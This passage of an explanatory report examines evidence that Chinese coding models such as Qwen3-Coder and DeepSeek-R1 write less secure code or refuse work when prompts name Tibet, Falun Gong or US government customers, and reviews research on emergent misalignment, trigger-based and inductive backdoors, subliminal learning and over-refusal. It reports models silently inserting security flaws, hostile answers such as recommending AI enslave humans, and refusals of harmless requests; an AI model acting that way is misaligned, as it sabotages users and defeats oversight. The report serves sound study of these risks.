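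The censorship did not spread to questions about food, geography, education or most technology, except when they concerned Taiwan. Asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Across all 40 questions, 81% of the answers about Taiwan showed significant censorship. These answers are the closest parallel to the disputed coding cases, in which the request is harmless and only a name in it is political. Pan and Xu found a similar case in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

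Political wording can also enter routine work. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China into tasks that only touched on politics. But when Ozerov ran Chinese models inside the software that turns them into coding agents, they typically refused less and leaned less towards China. Those were still political questions, but the result gives some reason to expect less political behaviour in a coding tool than in a chat window.

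### Routes from politics to code

Nobody has traced how censorship training would lead a model to write a login page with a security hole, which is very different from putting a slogan in an answer about Australia. There are several plausible explanations, and experiments support parts of them.

Censorship training can change answers on unrelated tasks through the way models represent refusal. While a model processes a prompt, its internal state is a long list of numbers called activations, and researchers can look for a direction, a pattern in those numbers that grows stronger or weaker. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such pattern behind refusals in each of 13 open-weight chat models. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless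 ones. Refusals on different subjects therefore seem to use the same mechanism, and a word that activates it can lead a model to refuse an innocent request. Western safety training has had this effect. Using a test called XSTest, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found that Llama 2 refused harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

Training a model to refuse to discuss Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, could link the name to the internal pattern that triggers refusals. That would explain refusals on unrelated tasks that mention the name, but not bad code. It would explain bad code only if the pattern also lowered the quality of the model's work when it was too weak to cause a refusal, and nobody has shown this.

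Censorship training might make answers on unrelated tasks worse through half-suppressed refusals. Suppose post-training rewards a model both for finishing programming tasks and for avoiding certain subjects. When a request combines the two, these goals conflict, and the model may comply with a shorter or more careless answer, such as a program that leaves out a password check. Consistent with this, Pan and Xu found that even after they excluded refusals, Chinese models gave shorter answers than American models on the full question set, while lengths were similar on the less sensitive questions. But these were essay-style answers about politics, which may be shorter just because they omit the censored facts. If half-suppressed refusals do damage code, the names that cause the most refusals should also get the worst programs when the model complies, which testers could check with data they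 already collect.

A third possibility is that censorship training strengthens the link between a group's name and negative words. Approved answers that describe the group as criminal or dangerous would do this, much as online parodies may have done for African American English. CrowdStrike suggested a similar explanation for DeepSeek's insecure code. Training could plausibly create such an association, since models learn associations this way, but there is less support for the idea that a negative association leads to security flaws. The model might write ruder comments and still produce safe code. State media in the pretraining text could also create the association without any censorship training.

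These effects could reach products whose makers never trained for censorship. Many companies build on Chinese open-weight models, and *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who did so struggled to remove the political slant. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less toward Beijing, but that the original slant could still appear. After Nous Research retrained Qwen3.8-27B, however, the model's propaganda rate fell from 22% to 0.9%.

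A model can also inherit a trait in a less obvious way, through distillation, which means training it on another model's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named owls as its favourite animal much more often, though the data never mentioned them. The effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base model. A preference can therefore pass through data that looks unrelated to it, but nobody has shown that a gap in code security can be passed on this way.

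### Emergent misalignment

The strongest reason to take such spillovers seriously is an experiment in which narrow training changed a model's behaviour far beyond the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw it didn't mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

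When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to its training, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways its developer had trained against. In some answers it recommended that AI enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a user who had only said they were bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers had selected these eight questions, and on a broader set fixed in advance the rate was about 6%. An open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, showed a weaker effect.

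The controls help show what caused the broad change. A model trained on secure answers to the same kind of request stayed well behaved. So did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user's message asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. It therefore mattered that the assistant appeared to be deceiving someone who trusted it, and not only that the code was insecure. A third model, trained to comply with harmful requests, complied with far more of them than the insecure-code model did but gave far fewer hostile answers to the open-ended questions, so the broad change was not a loss of the ability to refuse.

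The change could also depend on a cue. The team trained another version to write insecure code only when a short marker appeared in the prompt. About half of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned when the marker was present, compared with less than 0.1% when it was absent. The team planted the marker to trigger insecure code, but the hostile answers were a side effect.

One explanation is that the training strengthens a whole character. In text, someone who secretly sabotages a client's software usually behaves badly in other ways too, so the easiest way for a model to fit the examples may be to act like that sort of person in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation. OpenAI researchers found internal patterns in GPT-4o that resembled a malicious character, and turning the strongest of these up or down changed how misaligned the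 answers were. Fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour.

Emergent misalignment supports the censorship explanation for the disputed coding cases only by analogy. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and got hostile views, whereas the censorship explanation requires training on political views to produce insecure code. Their experiment shows that narrow training can affect distant tasks and that the effect can be limited to prompts containing a cue, but it does not show that political training affects code. Their training examples also all showed an assistant harming its user, while a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square is evasive but does not sabotage the user's work.

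### Triggers absent from the training data

Later work makes it more plausible that a narrow, trigger-like condition could arise without anyone planning it. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues report that a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to act in other conversations as if it were the 19th century. For example, it named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

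Researchers have also described *inductive backdoors*, in which neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data. One model was trained on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model's responses followed the goals of that film's killer Terminator, the opposite of those it was trained on. The model filled in this behaviour from what it had already learned about the films.

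A search of the training data for the trigger would have found nothing. This weakens the argument, in a disputed case, that such specific behaviour must have come from examples of it. A model trained to side with the Chinese government on political questions has already learned in pretraining who that government regards as an enemy, and it could in principle extend that attitude to customers the training data never named. But the researchers designed their data to produce strange generalisations, and we can only guess whether ordinary censorship data does the same. Someone who wanted to hide a trigger could also use the effect on purpose.

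### Removing the political training

The most direct test so far removed a model's political slant and checked whether its code changed. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes the test, which the Israeli company Hirundo ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B. The model repeatedly built the same web service, with user accounts and storage for private text, while the phrase naming the customer in the system prompt varied. Hirundo then attacked each finished app with ready-made exploits.

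At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. With 190 apps for each customer, that gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance, though it could be. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private text, compared with over a third for neutral customers. In a smaller sample where the prompt also asked for secure code, the figures were 74% for the US contractor and 59% for neutral customers.

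Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its political behaviour, using a method it calls behavioural unlearning. The share of censored or slanted answers on the company's own 500-question test fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. None of the three code gaps was still statistically significant. On ten other programming tasks, the retrained model's apps worked about as often as before, and attacks on them succeeded about as often, so the retraining had not made it a better programmer in general.

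This is the only experiment here that changes a model's politics and then measures its code, so it is better evidence than any analogy. But it covers only one model and one task, and Hirundo chose that task because it showed the clearest gap of the 11 it tried. Hirundo also sells the remedy, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no outside replication by 1 November 2026. In another comparison, the retrained model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. That remaining gap may be due more to the customer being a defence contractor than to its being American.

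The experiment also lacks a control for the effect of retraining itself. Retraining of any kind might make a model less sensitive to who the customer is. Testing a version retrained to forget some other subject, such as cooking, would show whether the political content mattered. The result doesn't rule out sabotage either, because the same retraining could have weakened a planted trigger tied to the same customers. Hirundo acknowledges that it can't tell from its study whether anyone put the gap into the model on purpose.

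## Does DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet or Falun Gong?

DeepSeek-R1 may write less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet or Falun Gong, but the public evidence is weaker than much of the news coverage implied. CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the model wrote less secure code when the system prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, and that it often refused to write code for Falun Gong. The evidence for the refusals is stronger. An independent attempt to reproduce the security gap found no difference, but it was too small to show that CrowdStrike was wrong.

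### The test

CrowdStrike put together 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. Every request began with the same system prompt, which described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The testers extended this prompt with a phrase describing the customer, such as "for a healthcare provider", or a political phrase, such as "run by the Falun Gong", or both. CrowdStrike considered all these phrases irrelevant to the tasks.

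CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with nothing added, and sent each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Its published lists contain 12 general descriptions of a customer and nine political settings, both including "none", plus 13 named organisations. The testers apparently combined every general description with every political setting and used the named organisations without a political setting, since 12 × 9 + 13 = 121.

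A second language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With nothing added to the system prompt, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system (the kind that runs a factory or waterworks) based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%. The relative increase is 43%, and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points. Nearly three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan customer still had no severe flaws.

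CrowdStrike ran the same prompts on other models, including Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's o3-mini (Fu, 2025, *DeepSeek Has 'Kill Switch' to Shut Down Topics That Beijing Wants Censored*). *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* (Bushell-Embling, 2025) gives the baseline rates for the models CrowdStrike chose to present. A Western reasoning model with 120 billion parameters wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time, slightly less often than R1. A Western model with 70 billion parameters and no reasoning step did so 51% of the time. A distilled version of R1, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did so 43% of the time.

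The published comparison of code security covers only the baseline. CrowdStrike did not give the Western models' rates for customers in Tibet, so readers can't check whether that phrase also made those models' code worse. CrowdStrike wrote that its findings largely carried over to the distilled model, often in a more extreme form. The bias may have passed to that model through R1's answers, but Llama may also have had some of it already. Telling these possibilities apart would require the missing Western figures.

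In the PayPal test, R1's program for the Tibetan financial institution had secret values written directly into the code, where anyone with a copy could read them. It also extracted users' data by an insecure method, and it wasn't valid PHP, the language the task required. R1 nevertheless wrote that the program followed "PayPal's best practices". Because the program can't run, it looks more like generally careless work than an attempt to sabotage the customer, though this is a single answer.

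In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website where local Uyghurs could meet and discuss their religion and culture. The site worked, but it didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see the users' data. In 35% of the repeated attempts, R1 also used insecure password hashing (the scrambling that protects passwords if someone steals the database) or none at all. A website for a football fan club had flaws too, but CrowdStrike considered them much less severe. This comparison adds little to the main test because CrowdStrike gave no rates for the football site, did not say how many times it ran either request, and included several sensitive terms in the Uyghur prompt.

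CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had specifically trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggested instead that political training may have caused emergent misalignment. But VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", and Uren quotes US congressman Darin LaHood, who took the research as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security.

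### Refusals that follow a complete plan

R1 refused 45% of the requests for code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so CrowdStrike could read what came before a refusal. In some cases the reasoning described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and raised the possibility that helping might break a policy, but R1 then decided to focus on the technical question. It wrote a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, and then gave only a one-line apology and refusal as its final answer.

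CrowdStrike was running the raw weights, so no outside filter could have cut the answer off. It called the behaviour an "intrinsic kill switch", but ordinary refusal training could produce the same result without a special mechanism if it mostly shaped the final answers and not the reasoning.

A difference between 45% and almost zero is far too large to be chance, and anyone can recognise a refusal without security expertise. So the name clearly changed what R1 did in CrowdStrike's set-up. The refusals make it harder to tell whether the programs R1 did write for Falun Gong were worse, because CrowdStrike did not explain how it handled them. If it counted refusals as harmless answers, they would hide some of the gap in code security. If it left them out, the remaining programs may come from a different mix of tasks than the baseline, perhaps one that is easier or harder to get right.

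### Could 27.2% be luck?

Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If CrowdStrike had tested only this phrase and its true rate were 19%, a result that high would occur about once in a thousand tries. But CrowdStrike tested 120 phrases. If none of them had an effect, the highest rate among them would still average 25.6%, and at least one phrase would reach 27.2% about 11% of the time.

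CrowdStrike did not do this calculation, which makes two assumptions that aren't quite true. The first is that the baseline is exactly 19%. CrowdStrike apparently measured the baseline on 250 answers too, so it could easily be a couple of points off. Allowing for that, the gap is 2.2 standard errors. For a single phrase, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, before any correction for the other 119 phrases.

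The other assumption is that all the answers are independent and have the same chance of a flaw. But every version used the same 50 tasks, some of which are surely easier than others, and this makes a fluke less likely. Suppose half the tasks never led to vulnerable code and the other half did so 38% of the time. The average would still be 19%, but the chance of at least one phrase reaching 27.2% would fall from 11% to about 2%. Without results for each task, nobody outside CrowdStrike can work out the right figure. CrowdStrike reported that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it did not say whether it had corrected for testing so many phrases. At the usual 5% threshold, about six of 120 phrases would look significant even if none had any effect.

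The choice of baseline matters even more. The natural baseline for measuring the effect of mentioning Tibet is a prompt for an industrial control system with no location. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, an earlier Tom's Hardware article summarising a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's tests, puts the figure for that prompt at 22.8%. If that figure comes from the same data as the 8.2-point gap, the control system accounts for almost half of the gap, and mentioning Tibet added the other 4.4 points, or 11 programs out of 250. Chance would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

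Tom's Hardware also gives a much higher rate, 42.1%, for code requested on behalf of the Islamic State. This is unlikely to be luck. R1 refused 61% of requests for this group, but even if only about 98 programs remained, the chance of any of 120 phrases rising so far above 22.8% would be well under 1%. However, developers everywhere train their models not to help the Islamic State because it is a terrorist organisation, so a model could handle such a request badly without any Chinese political training. R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, whereas Booz Allen later reported the opposite for apparent US government users of other Chinese models.

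A cluster of politically sensitive phrases at the top of the ranking would be stronger evidence than any single figure. Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong appear in 36 of the 120 phrases. If the ranking were random, the top five would all come from those 36 only about once in 500 times. CrowdStrike said that mentions of these three led to significantly less secure code, which suggests that it saw something like this. But its report gives a rate for only one such phrase, and Uren suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad result.

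CrowdStrike could answer this with the data it already has. If it combined the lists fully, it has 3,000 answers from the 12 versions of the system prompt that mention Tibet, and another 3,000 from the same 12 descriptions with no political phrase. A difference of just over two points between groups that large would be hard to attribute to chance, and the comparison would cancel out the effect of control systems.

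### Errors by the judge

All of these rates also depend on the model that judged the code. It was 91% accurate on 85 answers, or about 77 right and eight wrong, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%. CrowdStrike also reported an F1 score of 0.89, which combines the share of vulnerable programs the judge caught with the share of programs it flagged that really were vulnerable. Together, the two figures imply that between a third and a half of the 85 programs were vulnerable. That is far above R1's baseline of 19%, so the sample probably included a lot of code from weaker models, and the judge may be more or less accurate on R1's code.

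"Accuracy" here means agreement with one human annotator, and experts disagree about what counts as insecure. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), two experienced software engineers labeled the same 50 programs and agreed on only 33, mainly because one was stricter and rated 17 programs secure, while the other rated 30 secure. An AI judge agreed with each engineer slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other.

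Narrower questions help reviewers agree on whether code is secure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers checked each program for one particular weakness and agreed almost perfectly.

The effect of a judge's errors on a measured rate is simple to calculate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two probabilities, one for each kind of answer it has to recognise. Applied to this case, let θ be the true share of vulnerable programs, q₁ the chance that the judge flags a vulnerable program, and q₀ the chance that it passes a secure one. Then

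measured rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Suppose a judge catches 90% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags 9% of secure ones, which is close to the accuracy CrowdStrike reported. A measured vulnerability rate of 19% then corresponds to a true rate of about 12%, and 27.2% to about 22%. The true gap would be 10.1 points rather than the measured 8.2.

Suppose instead that R1's code is equally secure for everyone, but the judge wrongly flags 18% of secure programs when the customer is in Tibet, compared with 9% otherwise. The measured rates would again be 19% and 27.2%, and the whole gap would come from the judge. Correcting both rates with the same error estimates wouldn't reveal the problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that using one set of error estimates for two models can rank the models in the wrong order with high apparent confidence.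 The same could happen with two versions of a prompt.

Even a judge that never saw the system prompt could react to the political phrase, because the phrase can appear in the program's comments, variable names or page titles. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, showed that judges react to such details. They asked six models whether programs were correct, then added comments or changed names without altering what the code did. A comment that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs by up to 26.7 percentage points. Even a comment implying that the programmer was a beginner made it reject correct code more often.

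Moon and colleagues tested judgements of correctness, not security, and none of their comments mentioned a nationality or religion. So the judge is only a possible source of the gap CrowdStrike found. CrowdStrike could check by regrading the programs with the names removed, or by having people score separate samples with and without the political phrases.

### The failed replication

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh looked for the effect in four ways as part of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and describe the work in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They first copied CrowdStrike's method on a smaller scale, using two of its prominent phrases, a control phrase and 20 tasks, and ran each combination five times. An AI judge scored the code from 1 to 5, and they counted code scoring 3 or above as vulnerable. They saw no noticeable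 difference between the two political phrases and the control.

They then replaced the scale with yes-or-no questions suited to each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form. They again found no noticeable difference.

Third, they tested whether the phrases made R1 a worse programmer in general. They used problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and others modelled on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software. R1 solved them normally, even when they made the prompt much more provocative. In one version, the user worked for AquaFlow, an invented supplier of water-treatment systems that promoted Falun Gong's ideology and wanted to take over every Chinese company in its industry. R1 began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with "a Falun Gong terrorist group".

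Finally, they tried the two phrases and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test that Meta and CrowdStrike developed. It grades code by static analysis, in which a program scans the code for known dangerous patterns without running it. With no AI judge involved, they still found no noticeable difference.

The first of the four null results was likely whether or not the effect exists. The test had 100 answers per phrase. If the true rates of vulnerable code were 19% without a political phrase and 27.2% with one, a test of that size would detect the difference only about 28% of the time. The actual chance was even lower, because the judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a political phrase, as a reader of the published data noticed. A rate of 85% has no room for the same 43% relative increase. If a phrase raised the odds of a flaw by as much as in CrowdStrike's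 test, the rate would go from 85% to about 90%, and 100 answers per phrase would reveal this only about one time in five.

The high baseline also puzzled commenters. One initially suspected that the tasks were too hard or that the judge was flagging secure code as insecure. After reading R1's programs, the commenter agreed that the code was "wildly insecure" and suggested a separate marking guide for each task. Kroiz answered that the yes-or-no version had essentially done this. The commenter then accepted the method and concluded that the phrases might make R1's code slightly worse, but that its ordinary code was already bad.

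That doesn't explain why CrowdStrike measured 19%. The replication used different tasks, and many of them, such as looking up a user by name in a database, seem to have both a simple insecure solution and a safer one. The cut-off may also matter. CrowdStrike did not publish the score at which it called code vulnerable, and if it required a 4 where the replication required a 3, its rates would be much lower for the same programs.

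Static analysis avoids the ceiling but misses many flaws. Firouzi and Ghafari compared two widely used analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human reviews of 1,080 AI-written programs. Semgrep caught 54% of the vulnerable ones and CodeQL 34%, and both also flagged secure code. With error rates like these, a real gap of 8.2 points would appear as a gap of about two, which would be too small to distinguish from noise with 282 samples per phrase. On one benchmark, Lunghi and colleagues found that the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

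The near-absence of refusals in the third experiment is harder to dismiss, because CrowdStrike reported that R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, a rate that would show up in a handful of runs. CrowdStrike's prompts were a single sentence asking for a new program, while AquaFlow came with a long description and existing software to repair. A detailed technical job may make a political reaction less likely, as Ozerov's results with coding agents also suggest. Whatever the reason, even R1's refusals seem to depend heavily on how the request is framed.

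Kroiz and Singh cautioned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its experiment, that they themselves had no background in security, and that their own approach might have affected their results. They published mainly to warn others who might try the same thing.

R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test, but nobody appears to have published a larger one. If R1 writes insecure code about 19% of the time at baseline, about 410 answers per phrase would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap that CrowdStrike reported. Separating the effect of mentioning Tibet from the effect of mentioning the control system would take about 1,500 answers per phrase.

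## Do Chinese coding models write less secure code for American government users?

At least one Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, probably writes less secure code for some American customers. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, and Hirundo both reported this in 2026 using different methods, though neither could show that anyone intended it. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and Hirundo sells the retraining it recommends. The evidence about other Chinese models is much weaker.

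### Booz Allen's test

In May 2026 Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, on eight programming tasks. The models had to write a new program, such as a login system, in four tasks and add a feature to existing software in three. In the last task, they had to find security flaws in an app where the testers had planted ten.

The testers used the same kind of system prompt as CrowdStrike, in 27 versions. One had nothing added, and each of the others included a phrase about the customer, such as "for a United States federal agency" or "for a local restaurant". Some of the phrases named groups that Beijing opposes.

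Booz Allen reports 3,389 runs in its technical appendix but "more than 2,800" in its main report. It scored only 1,016 of the runs for security, using static analysis, a review by a language model and a search for known dangerous patterns. According to Fox News, analysts also checked some results by hand, and the flaws they looked for included passwords written into the code, outdated encryption and openings for SQL injection.

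The main result compares code written for a US federal agency with code written for no named customer. The table also shows how often each model refused a separate set of US government tasks about China, as reported in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US federal agency | Refusals of US government tasks about China |
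|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 0 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The changes in the chart match the written findings, with Qwen's score rising to 2.3 times its usual level. But Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, so the report's statement that Chinese models "produced less secure code in general" doesn't apply to all of them.

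The appendix states that the models "did not generate backdoors", and the main report adds that there is no proof of intentional flaws. In a webinar published with Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, one of the researchers compared the code to a castle wall with weak mortar but no secret gate. Another said of the root cause, "It's hard to say". The main report nevertheless calls the flaws "highly obfuscated" and warns of "this level of tradecraft", where "tradecraft" is a word usually used for spies' methods. Passwords left in code and SQL injection are common mistakes that security scanners look for.

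### How much weight the percentages can bear

Booz Allen did not publish the rates behind these percentages or say how many programs went into each comparison. Its chart of overall scores has a scale from 0 to 3.5 but no printed values, and neither chart has error bars. Running all 5 models once on all 8 tasks with all 27 system prompts in English and Mandarin would take 2,160 runs. The testers repeated key tests up to 15 times, but they did 3,389 runs in total, so they can't have repeated most combinations often.

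Suppose Booz Allen scored 60 programs written for the federal agency and 60 written for no named customer, in each case 15 runs of each of the four tasks that ask for a new program. Suppose also that the second group averaged one flaw per program and that flaws occurred independently. An increase of 130% would then be more than five standard errors, too large to be chance. An increase of 20% would be only about one standard error, as would Claude's decrease of 18%, and an increase of 5% would be much less than one. So the finding that "three of four" Chinese models wrote worse code could reflect one real effect and two chance differences.

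The way the testers chose what to repeat may also have exaggerated the effects. In the webinar, they explained that their software ran more tests than originally planned when it found a possible effect. This is sensible if the final figure is based only on the new runs, but if it also includes the first runs, any luck that made a result look interesting stays in the average.

Booz Allen attributes the gap between 3,389 runs and 1,016 scores to refusals, which would mean the models refused 70% of the time. But on the tasks about China, which the testers designed to provoke refusals, the five models refused an average of about 35% of the time. Unless refusals were far more common in Mandarin, many of the missing scores must have other causes. For example, an audit of existing code doesn't produce a new program to score.

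As with CrowdStrike's results for Falun Gong, refusals may also have changed the mix of tasks that were scored, which can create a gap even if no program got worse. Suppose a model averages one flaw on a simple task and four on a complex one. With equal numbers of each, the average is 2.5. If the model refuses half of the simple requests from the federal agency but none of the complex ones, the remaining programs average 3 flaws, an increase of 20%. MiniMax, the model that refused most often on the tasks about China, showed a change of the same size. Booz Allen could rule this out by publishing refusal rates for each task and customer.

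It is also unclear what the score measures. The charts show a "vulnerability score", the summary refers to the number of vulnerabilities, and a comment on Kimi refers to "vulnerability density", which normally means flaws per line of code. The researchers said in the webinar that Claude wrote much more code for the federal agency. If the score is a density, a program 22% longer with the same number of flaws would score 18% lower, so Claude's apparent improvement could come entirely from the extra length.

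The comparison with no named customer is a weak test of whether Qwen treats Americans worse. Mentioning any government agency may lead a model to write a more elaborate program, with more places for mistakes. The control-system phrase in CrowdStrike's test may have had a similar effect. A much better comparison would have been the version "for a People's Republic of China central government agency", one of Booz Allen's 27. If Qwen's score also doubled for the Chinese agency, the effect would have little to do with America. Booz Allen published no score for that version, or for the restaurant and the other neutral customers.

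Booz Allen also wrote five longer descriptions of the user, or personas, that differ in more than nationality. The neutral persona is a senior software engineer with no further details. The American one works for a defence contractor on "classified internal systems", must meet US government security standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". Any difference in the code a model writes for these two could come from the security requirements. Another pair is better matched, with one engineer at a Chinese telecom company and one working to American telecom standards, but Booz Allen published no results for it.

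The example printed beside the main chart uses the short phrase about a US government agency, so the percentages probably don't come from the personas. According to the appendix, however, the personas replaced the short phrases in all three kinds of task. If the percentages come from the American persona, Qwen's result is more surprising, because it wrote worse code despite instructions to write secure code. Claude's improvement would be less surprising, since it may have just followed those instructions.

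The test included only one American model, so it can't show that the difference depends on a model's country of origin. Kimi, a Chinese model, doesn't fit the pattern, and another American model might not either.

### China prompts and their Russian mirrors

Booz Allen's test of refusals had a better comparison. It paired requests from apparent US government users, one concerning China and the other Russia. In one pair, the user asked for a tool to detect either Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, or Cozy Bear, a group run by Russian intelligence. If a model refuses only the China request, the cause is the connection to China, whereas if it refuses both, the cause is probably the kind of work or the user.

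According to the researchers, the Chinese models consistently did the tasks about Russia and refused the ones about China "every time or almost every time". This fits censorship training. It also counts against the idea that the models refuse users for being American, because they would help the US military plan against Russia.

The published numbers don't fully support that description. Booz Allen's appendix states that every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases", but the refusal chart shows averages between 8% and 80% for those models. If the chart covers the same prompts, DeepSeek accepted most of them. The appendix also states that each prompt has two versions, but it lists 11 prompts about China and nine about Russia. The secure messaging app for Uyghurs abroad and the app for Chinese whistleblowers have no Russian version. The report uses the whistleblower app as the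 example printed with its refusal chart.

Selective refusal of China-related tasks is still the most plausible reading, especially for MiniMax and Qwen, and other researchers have measured similar political behaviour. But the mirrors tested refusals, not code security. Nobody has published a comparison of the flaws in, say, Qwen's Volt Typhoon detector and its Cozy Bear detector.

### Political reasoning during ordinary tasks

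Three of the models, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, showed their reasoning before answering, which gave the testers some evidence about how politics might affect code. In the webinar, one researcher described a programming task that was ordinary except that the prompt mentioned a US federal agency. Some models wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, and the researcher thought this distraction made the code worse.

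That resembles the half-suppressed refusals that might link censorship to bad code. The appendix details one example. When a tester asked MiniMax for air-defence software, its reasoning cited a rule against "assistance with military or warfare activities" and considered whether to refuse. It wrote the program anyway. The program tried to load six software packages that didn't exist, and Semgrep, a static analyser, found more problems in it than in any of MiniMax's other answers to the provocative prompts.

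The example shows that a model can consider refusing and then write bad code, but it doesn't show that considering refusal caused the bad code. Air-defence software is harder to write than a login page, and the highest count in a set of answers is partly due to luck. The rule doesn't mention China or the United States, and a Western developer could have a similar one.

The two models that refused most often, MiniMax and Qwen, also had the two largest increases in flaws. This gives the explanation some support, although five models are too few to establish a relationship. Kimi is harder to explain this way, because it cited Chinese law when it refused political requests but wrote no worse code for the federal agency. The evidence is weakest for Qwen, which had by far the largest change but showed only part of its reasoning.

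### The critics and Booz Allen's reply

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the published evidence did not fully support the report's stronger claims. He considered the prompts unnatural because a government employee is unlikely to tell a coding model that they work for the FBI. He also said such keywords may change a model's output in many ways. He saw too little evidence to verify the claims about cause or to extend them to Chinese models in general.

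Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is "a best practice" in security evaluations. In the webinar, its researchers also answered a similar objection from an unnamed European researcher. They said people at startups often mention the final customer, for instance when they need a login system good enough for a government contract.

This reply makes a good case that such phrases occur in real prompts, but it doesn't address Olejnik's point about causes. A realistic prompt can still change several things at once, and realism can't make up for the missing scores for the Chinese agency.

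Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher formerly at the think tank RAND, suggested that a model could also learn who the customer is from the files it reads. Coding agents read existing files automatically, and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the company or agency that owns it, so a user could reveal the customer without typing anything. Booz Allen's published results don't cover this, and a notice in a file may influence the model less than a statement in the system prompt.

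Heim called the study credible and its overall findings unsurprising, but found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted these triggers. Heim thought that the weaker code was more likely a side effect of training the models to follow the Communist Party's line, and that the difference in security was probably "not that large in practice". The four Chinese companies did not respond to Fox News.

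### Hirundo's attacks on finished apps

Hirundo avoided several of these problems in its October 2026 experiment, in which it retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove the model's political slant. Luria writes that the task (a web service that stores users' secrets) and the attacks on the finished apps came from BaxBench, a public benchmark. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack succeeded, so the measurement didn't depend on a language model's rating of the code.

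The most important comparison was between a US defence contractor and a Chinese one. Both prompts name a customer that does military work, so this comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of nationality than Booz Allen's does. There were 190 apps for each contractor, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 neutral apps, half with no named customer and half for a football fan club.

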